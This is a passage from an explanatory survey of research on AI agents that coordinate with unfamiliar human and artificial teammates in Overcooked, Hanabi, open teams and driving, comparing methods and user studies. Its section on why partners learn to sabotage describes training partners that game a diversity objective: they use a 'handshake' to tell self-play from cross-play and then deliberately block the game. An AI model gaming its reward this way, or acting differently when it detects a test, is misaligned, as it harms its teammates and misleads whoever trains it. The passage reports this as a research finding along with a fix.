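where n runs over the kinds of teammate that make up the type. In the table, 60% of all the cats are adults. With that weighting, the first method succeeds 50% of the time and the second 60%, so the ranking reverses. An agent in training faces the same risk if the teammates it meets vary with the policy it is trying out. More data of the same kind won't help, but drawing partners at random, whatever the agent is doing, should remove the link.

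### A teammate who changes

An agent can also become too sure of its beliefs. Suppose the new cook goes to the onions 20 times in a row. The odds in favour of the onion-fetcher are now more than 300 million to one. If the cook then switches to fetching dishes, each trip elsewhere divides the odds by only 3.5 (0.7/0.2), so it takes 16 such trips in a row before the agent considers the right type more likely. This is a problem because people often change how they play during a game, sometimes in response to the agent.

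*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent called TALENTS that keeps its beliefs from hardening. It uses a method from online learning called the fixed-share rule. After each observation, it updates the weight w of each type c in two steps:

w̃_c ∝ w_c · P(a | c)^η

w_c = (1 − α) · w̃_c + α/K

The first step applies Bayes' rule but weakens the evidence with the exponent η (0.2 in TALENTS). The second step takes a share α of the total weight (40% in TALENTS) and divides it equally among the K types, so every type keeps a weight of at least α/K.

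With two types, neither type's weight can fall below 20%. After the 20 trips to the onions, the onion-fetcher's weight would have levelled off below 60%, and two trips elsewhere would be enough to put the dish-fetcher ahead. TALENTS acts on whichever type has the most weight, so the right type only has to rank first, even by a small margin. The drawback is that the agent will also switch to the wrong type if a true onion-fetcher happens to make two trips elsewhere. In the real system, the agent has more evidence, because each type predicts which of 27 high-level actions the partner will take.

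TALENTS also learns its types from data. A neural network compresses stretches of play by artificial partners into eight numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to predict the partner's next actions. The program groups stretches with similar numbers into clusters, and each cluster becomes a type. The second network can also act as a partner of any given type, so the agent trains with these generated partners and is given each one's type.

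The tests used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and deadlines for orders. The table shows average scores with 12 held-out partners when the training partners were agents with built-in preferences, such as washing plates. GAMMA trains with partners from a similar generative network but doesn't sort them into types. The last column gives the scores of a single agent trained as a best response to the whole population.

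| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS did much better in the first two kitchens, but in the ring its lead over the single agent is within the margin of error. It did worse in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone. This is probably because many of its generated partners were unskilled, so it rarely earned a reward there during training.

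To test the fixed-share rule, the researchers replaced the partner with one with a different preference after 1,200 of the game's 2,400 steps. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step earned less in the second half than the full version. An earlier, shorter account of the work, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), explains that this version's belief in the original partner had become too strong to reverse.

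The researchers also recruited 119 people online. Each played one four-minute game with each of the three agents in one of three kitchens. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. Players also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the single best response, but not significantly more so than GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The test statistics suggest that this left about 86 people in the comparison of scores and about 64 in the ratings. No one played with the version without the sharing step, so the study doesn't show how much the fixed-share rule helped with human partners.

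The rule also offers a limited guarantee for teammates who aren't in the library. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* says the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy it trained with. But the mathematical bound is on errors in predicting the partner's actions, not on the team's score, and two partners can act alike on most steps yet need very different responses. The paper acknowledges that TALENTS generalises only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data.

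### Choosing among specialists

An agent trained with a population of partners could in principle learn to identify its current partner without explicit beliefs, if its network has a memory. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) argues that such agents often settle for a compromise strategy that works tolerably with every partner. A compromise is easier to learn than several strategies and a way to choose between them.

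In a 16-round signalling game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number or passes. A right guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and Bob then learns the number. Different Alices use different codes, and there are 24 ways to match the four signals to the four numbers. A single Bob trained with several Alices did about as well as a Bob that chose among specialists, but fell behind as the number of Alices grew.

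Ni and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents in Overcooked and grouped them by cross-play, which is how well the agents score when two pairs swap partners. The similarity of two pairs is their average cross-play score divided by their average score with their own partners. For example, if each pair scores 200 on its own and the two mixed pairs average 140, the similarity is 0.7. A clustering algorithm formed the groups and determined how many there were, and the researchers trained one best response to each group.

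To choose among these specialists during a game, the agent uses networks that predict the partner's next action, such as picking up an onion from the pile or putting one in a particular pot. One network was trained on all the groups, and each of the others on a single group. At every step, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions are closest to the general network's and switches to that group's specialist.

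With ten held-out partners, choosing among specialists matched or beat the single best response in six of seven kitchens when the agent could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when it couldn't. When the researchers increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in Counter Circuit, both methods improved, but choosing among specialists improved more.

The choice worked best when it drew on the whole game so far instead of only the latest steps. The held-out partners never changed their policies, so old evidence stayed reliable, and the result need not contradict the case for forgetting in TALENTS. Ni and colleagues note that a shorter memory might suit a partner who changes strategy. They also found that a rival method with Bayesian updating chose the same action as the partner's original teammate more often, yet scored lower on average, perhaps because some mistakes reduce the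 score far more than others.

### Adapting without a list of types

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use no explicit types in *CooT*. Their model, also called CooT, is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. Its input is a record of the last five games with the current partner and the present situation. They trained it on games between 36 artificial partners with different hidden preferences and an agent that had learned a best response to each. CooT learned to predict that agent's next action. Its parameters stay fixed during play, but its behaviour changes as the record of past games changes.

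CooT starts with an empty record, so its play with unfamiliar artificial partners in Overcooked improved over roughly the first 15 games. Across five kitchens it averaged 69 points, against 56 for a single agent that had a within-game memory and was trained on the same kind of partners. CooT's average was still only 57% of what a best response to each partner would earn. Its advantage was biggest in kitchens that demand close coordination, but the single agent averaged slightly more in two of the five. CooT also did best in a simulated football exercise with two teammates, with 2.5 goals per game against 2.0 for the runner-up.

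Wang and colleagues also switched CooT's partner without warning, for example from one that tended to keep moving to one that tended to stand still. CooT took one to six games, 3.67 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner. TALENTS is faster, adjusting within a game. Like TALENTS, CooT benefits from forgetting. Its performance improved as the researchers lengthened the record up to five games, then worsened with longer records, probably because the oldest games no longer reflected how the partner was playing.

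In a study with 36 people, each person played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents.

| Agent | Average score with people | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 18 |
| Agent trained with a varied population (MEP) | 53.0 | 8 |
| Imitation of the same best responses (BC) | 51.0 | 5 |
| Agent trained with hidden-preference partners (HSP) | 40.5 | 5 |

CooT was clearly ahead, although its rating for adaptivity was only slightly higher than MEP's (3.1 against 2.9). Tests with artificial partners can also be misleading. In the same kitchen, HSP averaged 41 points with artificial partners and simple imitation averaged 26, but with people, imitation scored over 10 points more than HSP.

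When an agent will work with a partner for longer, it can keep learning, but relearning the whole task for each new partner would be wasteful. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) splits the agent's network into one part for the rules of the task and another for the conventions of a particular partner. With a new partner, the agent keeps the rules part and learns only a new conventions part. With a familiar partner in a new but similar task, it does the reverse. For 10 tasks and 20 partners, the agent learns 30 parts instead of 200 separate policies.

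This saves effort only if partners carry their conventions from one task to another, an assumption the researchers tested in a study with pairs of people. Even if it holds, a new partner has to put up with some bad games while the agent learns, so the approach doesn't solve the problem of cooperating with someone the agent has just met.

### Teams that change size

All these kitchens have two cooks, but a rescue team can gain or lose members during a job. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) studies open teams, in which teammates with different frozen policies come and go without notice. An ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed size, so it is poorly suited to a team whose size changes. The number of possible joint actions also grows quickly with the size of the team. If each teammate has six possible actions, three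 teammates can act in 216 combinations and five in 7,776.

Rahman and colleagues use graph neural networks, which represent each agent as a point in a network and apply the same calculations to every point and link, however many there are. One part of the system predicts what each teammate will do, and another estimates the value of a combination of actions by the whole team. The agent then averages over its predictions to find the value of its own action a:

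Q(s, a) = Σ_b P(b | s) · Q(s, a, b)

where b runs over the teammates' combined actions. This is the same averaging that turns a game with a frozen partner into a single-agent problem, except that the agent has to estimate the teammates' policies as it goes. The method significantly outperformed several alternatives. A later version, *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), extends the work to teams whose members can see only part of what is going on.

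In most of this research, the teammates know how to work with each other. That may not be true after a disaster, when robots from several manufacturers arrive at the same site. Zhang, Liang and Wu (2026), in *Multi-party Agent Relation Sampling for Multi-party Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train agents to work with several groups at once, where each group has its own conventions and no experience of the others. They produced the groups with five different learning algorithms. Their method, MARS, represents the team as a graph that links every pair of agents within a group, but only a few randomly chosen agents across groups. With two groups of five, the graph has 20 links within the groups and a few between them, instead of the 45 needed to link every pair.

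Zhang and colleagues tested MARS on a predator-and-prey game and four battles from the video game StarCraft II, mostly with two unfamiliar groups. MARS did best in four of the five tasks and learned faster in the other, a battle of 10 units against 11. Leaving out most of the links between groups made no difference in teams of three, which have few such links, but it helped in the larger battles.

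## What does an agent learn from a model of a human player?

Most of the teammates in these studies were artificial, even when the aim was to work with people. A more direct approach is to record people playing together, build a program that imitates them, and train the agent to play with it. Carroll and colleagues did this in Overcooked in 2019, and researchers still use their method and data.

### Cloning the cooks

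Carroll and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had them play in pairs for about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored below roughly what one person could score alone. That left 12 to 17 games for each of the five kitchens.

They turned these records into human models by behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction task. A neural network receives a recorded situation s and gives a probability to each of the six possible moves. Training makes the moves that people actually chose as probable as possible:

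minimise −Σ log π(a | s), summed over the recorded situations s and moves a

Training the clone does not use the reward, so the clone learns what people do but not whether it works. Because they had so few games, Carroll and colleagues described each situation with 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in the same place.

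For each kitchen, they split the games into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone became the agent's training partner and the other became the human proxy. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone because they expected real people to outplay that clone. Most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

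### Training with the clone

In most kitchens, an agent learning a best response to the frozen clone never became a good cook if it trained with a competent clone from the start. The clone could earn the shared points alone, so the agent let it do the work. Carroll and colleagues therefore started the agent in self-play and gradually replaced its partner with the clone. They skipped this step in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

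They compared this clone-trained agent with a self-play agent and with one from population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another and the program repeatedly replaced the worst with a copy of the best that had slightly altered training settings. They also tried using the clone itself as the agent. Finally, they trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the human proxy. Its performance shows roughly what the method could achieve if the human model were exact.

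When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population-based agents struggled to do even as well as the clone, although they had scored extremely well with their own partners. The agent trained with the clone did much better and came closer to the gold standard. It still fell short because the clone it trained with differed from the proxy, even though both imitated people from the same pool.

### Sixty people

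Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with only one type of agent, for 400 time steps in each of the five kitchens. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, it scored about the same as the better of the other two. The clone was a poor model of people in those two kitchens.

Overall, the type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). People scored significantly more with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) or the population-based agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, they also scored significantly more with it than pairs of people had scored together. Imitation rarely surpasses the people it copies, so this suggests that training a best response to the clone achieved more than copying people would have.

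These figures exclude 41 games. Some had broken records, and in many others the players made no real attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspected that these players were testing the agent's limits because they had heard that their partner was an AI. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). The paper reports p < 0.01 for the overall difference with these games included, but its F value, 4.10 with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.018. Excluding the games makes sense for measuring how well an agent helps someone who wants soup, but an agent will also meet people who want to test it.

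The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people, unlike the proxy, adjust to an agent's habits. This would mostly help the self-play agents, whose habits were the most rigid.

### Two pots and two directions

Carroll and colleagues also report informal observations of how the agents played. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, but the self-play agent used only the top one. When its human partner began filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for a soup from the top pot that nobody was going to deliver. The clone-trained agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

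In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents usually stuck to one direction of travel for any given part of the task. They kept bumping into people coming the other way until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent could lead or follow. When carrying a dish to collect a soup, it took the shortest route even if someone was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to go in the same direction as its partner.

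The agent didn't always learn to do its share of the work. In one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, reinforcement learning went badly, and the agent left most of the hard work to the human model. The pair still earned points because the model did that work regardless.

The agent also could not learn to use people's ability to adapt. The clone's moves depend only on the current situation, so it responds to an agent the same way at step 300 as at step 1. A person could soon learn to rely on an agent that always steps aside to the left, for example, but the clone could not, so training would not reward the agent for being predictable.

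### People who err consistently

One way to get a better human model is to start from a theory of how people make mistakes. A common theory, Boltzmann rationality, says that people usually choose well and make worse choices less often the more they cost. The probability of a whole sequence of moves τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · return of τ)

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that this treats mistakes as independent of each other, whereas people tend to repeat theirs. In their example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. The model still confidently predicts B on the fifth day.

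Suppose 30% of commuters habitually take A and 70% take B, and everyone follows their habit nine days in ten. A model that treats each day as a separate noisy choice gives A a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% every morning, whatever a commuter did before. A model that tracks habits also starts at 34%, but after four days of A it assigns almost all its probability to the A habit and gives A a probability of 90% the next morning.

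Laidlaw and Dragan build this in by applying the formula to policies instead of sequences of moves:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

A person's policy can have a somewhat lower expected return than the best policy, but the person sticks to it, so each move helps predict the next. There are too many policies to list, so a neural network generates them. It takes the current situation and 1,000 random numbers as input, and each set of numbers produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for producing policies that score well and differ from each other. Training requires the game's reward function but no data from human players.

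In three Overcooked kitchens, this model predicted the moves of Carroll and colleagues' players about as well as a clone did, by updating its beliefs during a single three-minute game. Boltzmann rationality did no better than chance. The comparison is a little misleading because people stood still on most steps, so a model can score well just by predicting that they won't move. With those steps removed, Boltzmann rationality improved but still did worse than the other two, and this model predicted the right move slightly less often than the clone.

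Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents with partners drawn from each model. When paired with a cloned human proxy, agents trained on the policy distribution did better than those trained on Boltzmann rationality and came close to the score of the agent trained with a clone. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's moves made little difference, although the partners' habits should have made memory useful. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train. They didn't test any of the agents with people.

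### Starting from competent play

Yang and colleagues keep behaviour cloning but change its starting point. A new network normally starts with random parameters, so it initially predicts that people act at random and must use scarce human data to learn the basics of cooking. Yang and colleagues first train a network by self-play until it is nearly optimal, then continue training it on the human records, so it only has to learn from them how people fall short of perfect play. They call the self-play starting point an optimal behaviour prior.

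In a harder test, a single model had to play in any of about 10 trillion small kitchens and received the full state of the game instead of hand-picked features. A plain clone never delivered a soup in the five test kitchens, but a clone that started from near-optimal play did, and its scores were much closer to those of the player it imitated.

Average prediction error, the usual measure of a human model, did not reveal this difference. It was 1.60 for the plain clone and 1.70 for the one with the better start, so the plain clone looked slightly more accurate even though it never finished a soup. It had learned to predict "wait" too often, but "wait" was correct about half the time.

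Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by slim margins. But the "human" in these experiments was a program that planned its next task efficiently and paused on half of its turns. This player is nearly optimal apart from the pauses, which suits a method that starts from optimal play. Yang and colleagues report similar results in preliminary tests with two noisier programs, but they leave tests with people to future work.

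### Staying close to human play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a human model has to cover players of very different strength. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a clone, a model that imitates people's moves, on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, where the average score was just under 16. The clone predicted 64% of people's moves and scored 19.72 when playing with itself, partly because it always chose the most likely move, avoiding people's occasional lapses. But clones tend to imitate strong players badly because they don't look ahead as those players do.

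Hu and colleagues let the model look ahead while holding it close to human play. A search program estimates the value Q(h, a) of each move a after history h by simulating how the game might continue. The model then favours moves according to

P(a) ∝ π_clone(a | h) · exp(Q(h, a) / λ)

The parameter λ sets how closely the model sticks to human habits. Suppose people make one move 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. With λ = 1, the rarer move needs to be worth about 2.5 points more before the model prefers it. With λ = 10, it needs to be worth about 25 points more, which is the maximum score in a game. Hu and colleagues used a range of λ values to model players from average to exceptional. These models scored from 21.81 to 22.66 when paired with copies of themselves.

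They then trained a best response to these models, with a small penalty for moves that people would rarely make. The penalty makes the agent less likely to learn signals that work with the model but would confuse a person. During play, the agent also searches ahead, but it stays close to its trained policy unless the search finds a serious mistake.

In a test of the new agent, 56 people each played one game with it, one with an ordinary best response to the plain clone, and one with a human expert. To hide which partner was human, usernames were random and the agents paused before moving.

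| Partner | All 56 people | 17 beginners | 23 intermediate players | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 23.1 |
| Best response to plain clone | 16.7 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Human-regularised agent | 17.2 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 |

The remaining two people were newcomers to the game. Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents were better partners for strangers than the human experts were. That lead is uncertain, because each overall average has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The difference between the two agents was not significant. Experts did best with other experts, probably because they shared well-known conventions.

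In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned money for each point. They averaged 22.23 points with the new agent and 21.21 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097), and reached a perfect score in 32% and 23% of games respectively (p = 0.058). These results suggest, but don't prove, that the regularisation and search helped. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately, so it isn't clear which mattered. The ordinary best response did notably well when it had plenty of data.

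### How much human data does it take?

Few tasks have 240,000 recorded games to learn from. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tests how agents do with less data by releasing only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games of Hanabi. Its human proxies were trained on a much larger private collection of over 100,000 two-player and 46,000 three-player games. They start as clones of human players and then improve through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the clone. The self-play stage made them far less fragile, as the three-player clones scored zero in 66% to 76% of games with themselves and the finished proxies in less than 1%. However, the proxies predicted people's moves a little less accurately than the clones did.

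A clone trained on the small two-player dataset averaged only 2.12 points with the proxies, but an agent trained as a best response to such a clone averaged 19.41. A model that plays badly can still be a useful training partner, presumably because the agent can learn from it what human players mean by their hints, even when the model can't finish a game. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, scored higher still, at 21.04.

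With a clone trained on the full collection, the best response scored 22.59. That score is inflated because the proxies the agent played with came from the same games. In three-player Hanabi, the extra data raised the score from 11.89 to 18.80. People had not yet played with any of the proxies, so it is unknown how well these scores carry over to people.

Human data may go further when they guide self-play instead of supplying the partner. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a driving program this way. They cloned human drivers from a small sample of recordings, froze the clone, and then trained the program in traffic made up of its own copies. The program's reward covered only reaching its destination safely, and a penalty discouraged it from driving differently from the clone:

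total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ · (average divergence of the program's choices from the clone's)

The test put each program among recorded human drivers, who followed their original paths whatever it did.

| Human driving used | Collisions the program caused | Left the road | Reached its goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
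| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Training with half an hour of human driving data cut the collisions the program caused by two thirds, and more data helped little. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of cases. But the penalty also made the program leave the road more often, so with 30 minutes of data its overall success rate was no better than with none. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the program, so the test doesn't show whether real drivers would find it easy to share a road with.

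Overcooked researchers still rely on the 2019 recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains its clones on them. It uses 9 to 14 games per kitchen for the training clone and only 3 to 5 for the clone that serves as the human proxy.

### Human habits or just noise?

A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it takes the agent into situations it would otherwise never see. The whole benefit might come from this variety rather than from the clone's resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely for two reasons.

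One reason was that population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet agents trained this way failed in the same way as self-play agents. This is weak evidence, since the population contained just three agents with the same network design, all trained together. Their other reason came from agents that plan instead of learning, which work out a new plan at every step and so never face an unfamiliar situation. In the two kitchens where Carroll and colleagues could run a planner, one designed for a perfect partner still did badly with the human proxy, while one given an exact model of the proxy did well. This is better evidence that expectations about the partner matter in themselves. But a planner that used the training clone as its model of the proxy often got stuck in loops and earned little or no reward, so an inexact model was not enough for planning.

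Laidlaw and Dragan's results also count against noise as the full explanation. Their Boltzmann-rational partners made many random mistakes, but agents trained with them tended to do poorly with the proxy. Agents did better when trained with partners that had consistent habits, even though those habits didn't come from human data. Whether a partner's deviations from perfect play follow a pattern seems to matter more than whether the pattern was copied from particular people. Still, the proxy was itself a clone, which probably favours agents trained with clones.

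The driving study separates the two explanations in another way, because its training traffic contained no human model. Human data still reduced the collisions the program caused, which is hard to explain by more varied partners alone. But the penalty changed how the program's copies drove, so it may also have changed the situations they faced.

However, Yang and colleagues found that a self-play agent trained across a huge range of kitchens did better with their simulated human than an agent trained with the plain clone. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that enough variety might recover most of what self-play loses. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the plain clone was a very poor partner and the simulated human had few habits to learn. Fictitious co-play is stronger evidence against needing a human model. It trains an agent with a varied set of artificial partners, and it beat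 the clone-trained agent without using any human data.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods with 80 people and got the opposite result. In Counter Circuit, the clone-trained agent averaged 53.5 points and the fictitious co-play agent 26.2. In a new kitchen with a choice of onion or tomato soup, the scores were 85.3 and 34.4. An agent trained with a more diverse artificial population beat the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit, with 76.2 points, but scored lower than it in the new kitchen, with 64.0.

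Liang and colleagues also tried to combine the two sources. Their method, GAMMA, which TALENTS later competed with, trains a network that can play in many styles, whereas a single clone blends everyone in the records into one player. Trained on human records alone, the network was a better training partner than the clone in Counter Circuit (59.7 points) but not in the new kitchen (77.5). The best version first learned from many games between artificial agents, then used the human records to adjust its play and concentrate on humanlike styles. The agent trained with it averaged 91.1 in Counter Circuit and 93.1 in the new kitchen, the highest scores in both, although its lead over the clone-trained agent in the new kitchen was not statistically significant.

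## Can a varied set of artificial partners stand in for people?

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent only with artificial partners. They chose partners that, like people, differ in the conventions they follow and in how well they play. Much of the later work on artificial partners builds on this method, which they call fictitious co-play.

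### Thirty-two agents at three stages of training

In the first stage of fictitious co-play, 32 agents that differ only in their random seeds learn Overcooked by self-play. Self-play settles on conventions more or less by chance, so separate runs can produce different ones without anyone having to list them.

The training program also saves a copy of each agent every 10 million steps. Strouse and colleagues keep three copies of each: the untrained agent, the finished one, and the one whose score is closest to half the final score. These stand in for a beginner, an expert and someone in between. They require no extra training, because the run produces them anyway.

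In the second stage, the researchers freeze all 96 copies and train a new agent as a best response to the whole set, drawing a partner at random for each episode. The agent's network has memory, so it can adjust to a partner during a game. Since the partners can't adapt to it, the agent learns to follow their conventions, even poor ones.

To find out which differences among partners mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained some agents without the earlier copies, and others with partners whose networks varied in size and in whether they had memory. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps across all five kitchens.

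| Training partners | With human proxy | With unfamiliar self-play agents of mixed skill | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All three copies, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished agents only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the earlier copies cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. Thirty-two experts with different seeds were not enough, probably because an expert rarely stands idle or abandons a task halfway, so the agent never learned to cope with a partner who does. The last column is biased toward fictitious co-play, since a third of the partners it trained with were also untrained. The comparison with the human proxy is fairer because the proxy was not in the training set.

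More partners helped up to a point. Deliveries with the proxy rose from 8.4 using 4 self-play agents to 10.6 using 32, but only to 10.8 using 128.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a changing series of agents. After every two games, players said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, a clone-trained agent, or an agent from a population of 32 that had learned together (p < 0.001 for each). Leaving out the earlier copies again lowered the score significantly.

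People preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all the others, though only narrowly to the clone-trained one (p = 0.047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the jointly trained population, even though those two didn't differ significantly in deliveries, so a score evidently doesn't measure everything people value in a partner.

The fictitious co-play agent moved on 35% of steps, and moved more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. This suggests it spent less time blocked. One player wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". People rarely moved, which fully trained self-play agents are not used to.

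In kitchens with two pots, people used both about equally. So did the fictitious co-play agent, which used its more frequent pot about 55.5% of the time. All the other agents used one pot much more than the other, as Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent had done.

Strouse and colleagues trained the rival clone on very little data. They recorded five games per kitchen and split them between that clone and the human proxy, so the clone learned from about two and a half games per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games per kitchen to split. Strouse and colleagues say their clones performed comparably, but their study shows only that varied artificial partners can beat a human model built from a handful of games.

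They also list limits of their method. Someone has to select the partners by hand, a more complex game might need an unrealistic number of them, and every partner learns from the game's official score, which may not be what people care about.

### Different movements or different strategies?

Random seeds don't guarantee different conventions. If one way of playing is easier to learn than the rest, most runs will find it. Many later methods therefore reward the partners for being different from each other as well as for playing well:

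maximise Σ J(π_i, π_i) + α · D(π_1, …, π_K)

J(π_i, π_i) is partner i's return in self-play, D measures how much the K partners differ, and α sets how much the difference counts. The main disagreement is over D.

Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), a variant of fictitious co-play, is one of the comparisons in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023). MEP's D is the entropy of the population's average policy, which is high when the next move is hard to predict without knowing which partner is playing. Suppose half the partners always turn left at a fork and half always turn right. The average policy is then fifty-fifty, with an entropy of one bit. But the entropy is also one bit if every partner tosses a coin to choose, even though none of them follows a convention that an agent could learn.

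TrajeDi, short for trajectory diversity, compares whole games instead of single moves. Its D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = H(average of the partners' trajectory distributions) − average of H(each partner's trajectory distribution)

H is entropy, and a trajectory is the full sequence of situations and moves in a game. At the fork, the group of left-turners and right-turners still scores one bit, but the group of coin-tossers scores zero, because each coin-tosser is as varied as the whole group.

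Even so, partners can take different paths without requiring anything different from the agent. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call such differences superficial in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*. In their example, two players score by meeting at landmark A or landmark B. A population with many winding routes to A has very varied trajectories, but "go to A" is the best response to every partner in it. An agent trained with these partners will fail with one who heads for B.

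Their method, BRDiv, trains a best response alongside each partner and evaluates every pairing of partner and response. It rewards high returns when a partner is paired with its own best response and low returns when it is paired with another partner's. Two partners that both walk to A score badly because either response works with both.

Yu and colleagues paired agents with behavior-cloned human proxies in the Counter Circuit kitchen, testing both starting positions. Agents trained with TrajeDi partners averaged 60 and 54 points in the two positions, compared with 96 and 93 for fictitious co-play and 109 and 111 for maximum entropy population-based training (MEP). Of the three methods, training with partners chosen for varied trajectories therefore worked worst in that kitchen, while maximizing entropy worked best despite its theoretical weakness.

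### Why partners learn to sabotage

Partners can also earn a reward for being incompatible. Three methods called LIPO, ADVERSITY and CoMeDi do this by giving partners credit for low cross-play scores. In CoMeDi, which Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, introduced, partners join the set one at a time. Before any correction, the quantity that a new partner π_n tries to maximise is

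J(π_n, π_n) − α · J(π_n, π*)

where π* is the existing partner that the newcomer works best with. If the two already play well together, the newcomer adds little to the set.

This objective has a serious loophole. Suppose α is 1 and the existing convention earns 200 points. A new convention that earns 180 with itself and 60 with the old one scores 120. Another candidate cooks just like the existing partner, except that it first puts a plate in an odd place. It carries on cooking if its teammate picks up the plate, and otherwise blocks the kitchen for the rest of the game. The plate routine loses 5 points, so this candidate earns 195 with itself and 0 with the existing partner, and scores 195. Training will favour it, although it offers no new way of cooking and would ruin a game with any partner that didn't know to pick up the plate.

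Sarkar and colleagues call the plate routine a handshake. The partner uses it to distinguish self-play, where training rewards it for points, from cross-play, where training penalises it for them. CoMeDi makes this signal unreliable by adding a third kind of game, called mixed-play. Mixed-play starts with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, then switches without notice to pure self-play, and the return after the switch counts in the partner's favour. A partner whose plate goes untouched may therefore lose reward by sabotaging the game, because the game may be about to switch to self-play, where soup earns it points.

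They tested this in a game where two players move along a line of five spaces and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of cross-play games, and every mixed-play weight they tried reduced this to zero. But with the largest weight, the second partner played identically to the first in 24% of games, so too strong a correction removes the variety the method was meant to create. A middle weight gave a perfect self-play score and the best match with a hand-written partner that the first partner had played badly with.

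ADVERSITY, a method built for Hanabi, deals with sabotage using an idea from off-belief learning: it reinterprets what a player has seen so that the same history could equally well have come from self-play or cross-play. This requires hidden information, such as unseen cards, so the method can't help in Overcooked, where both players see everything.

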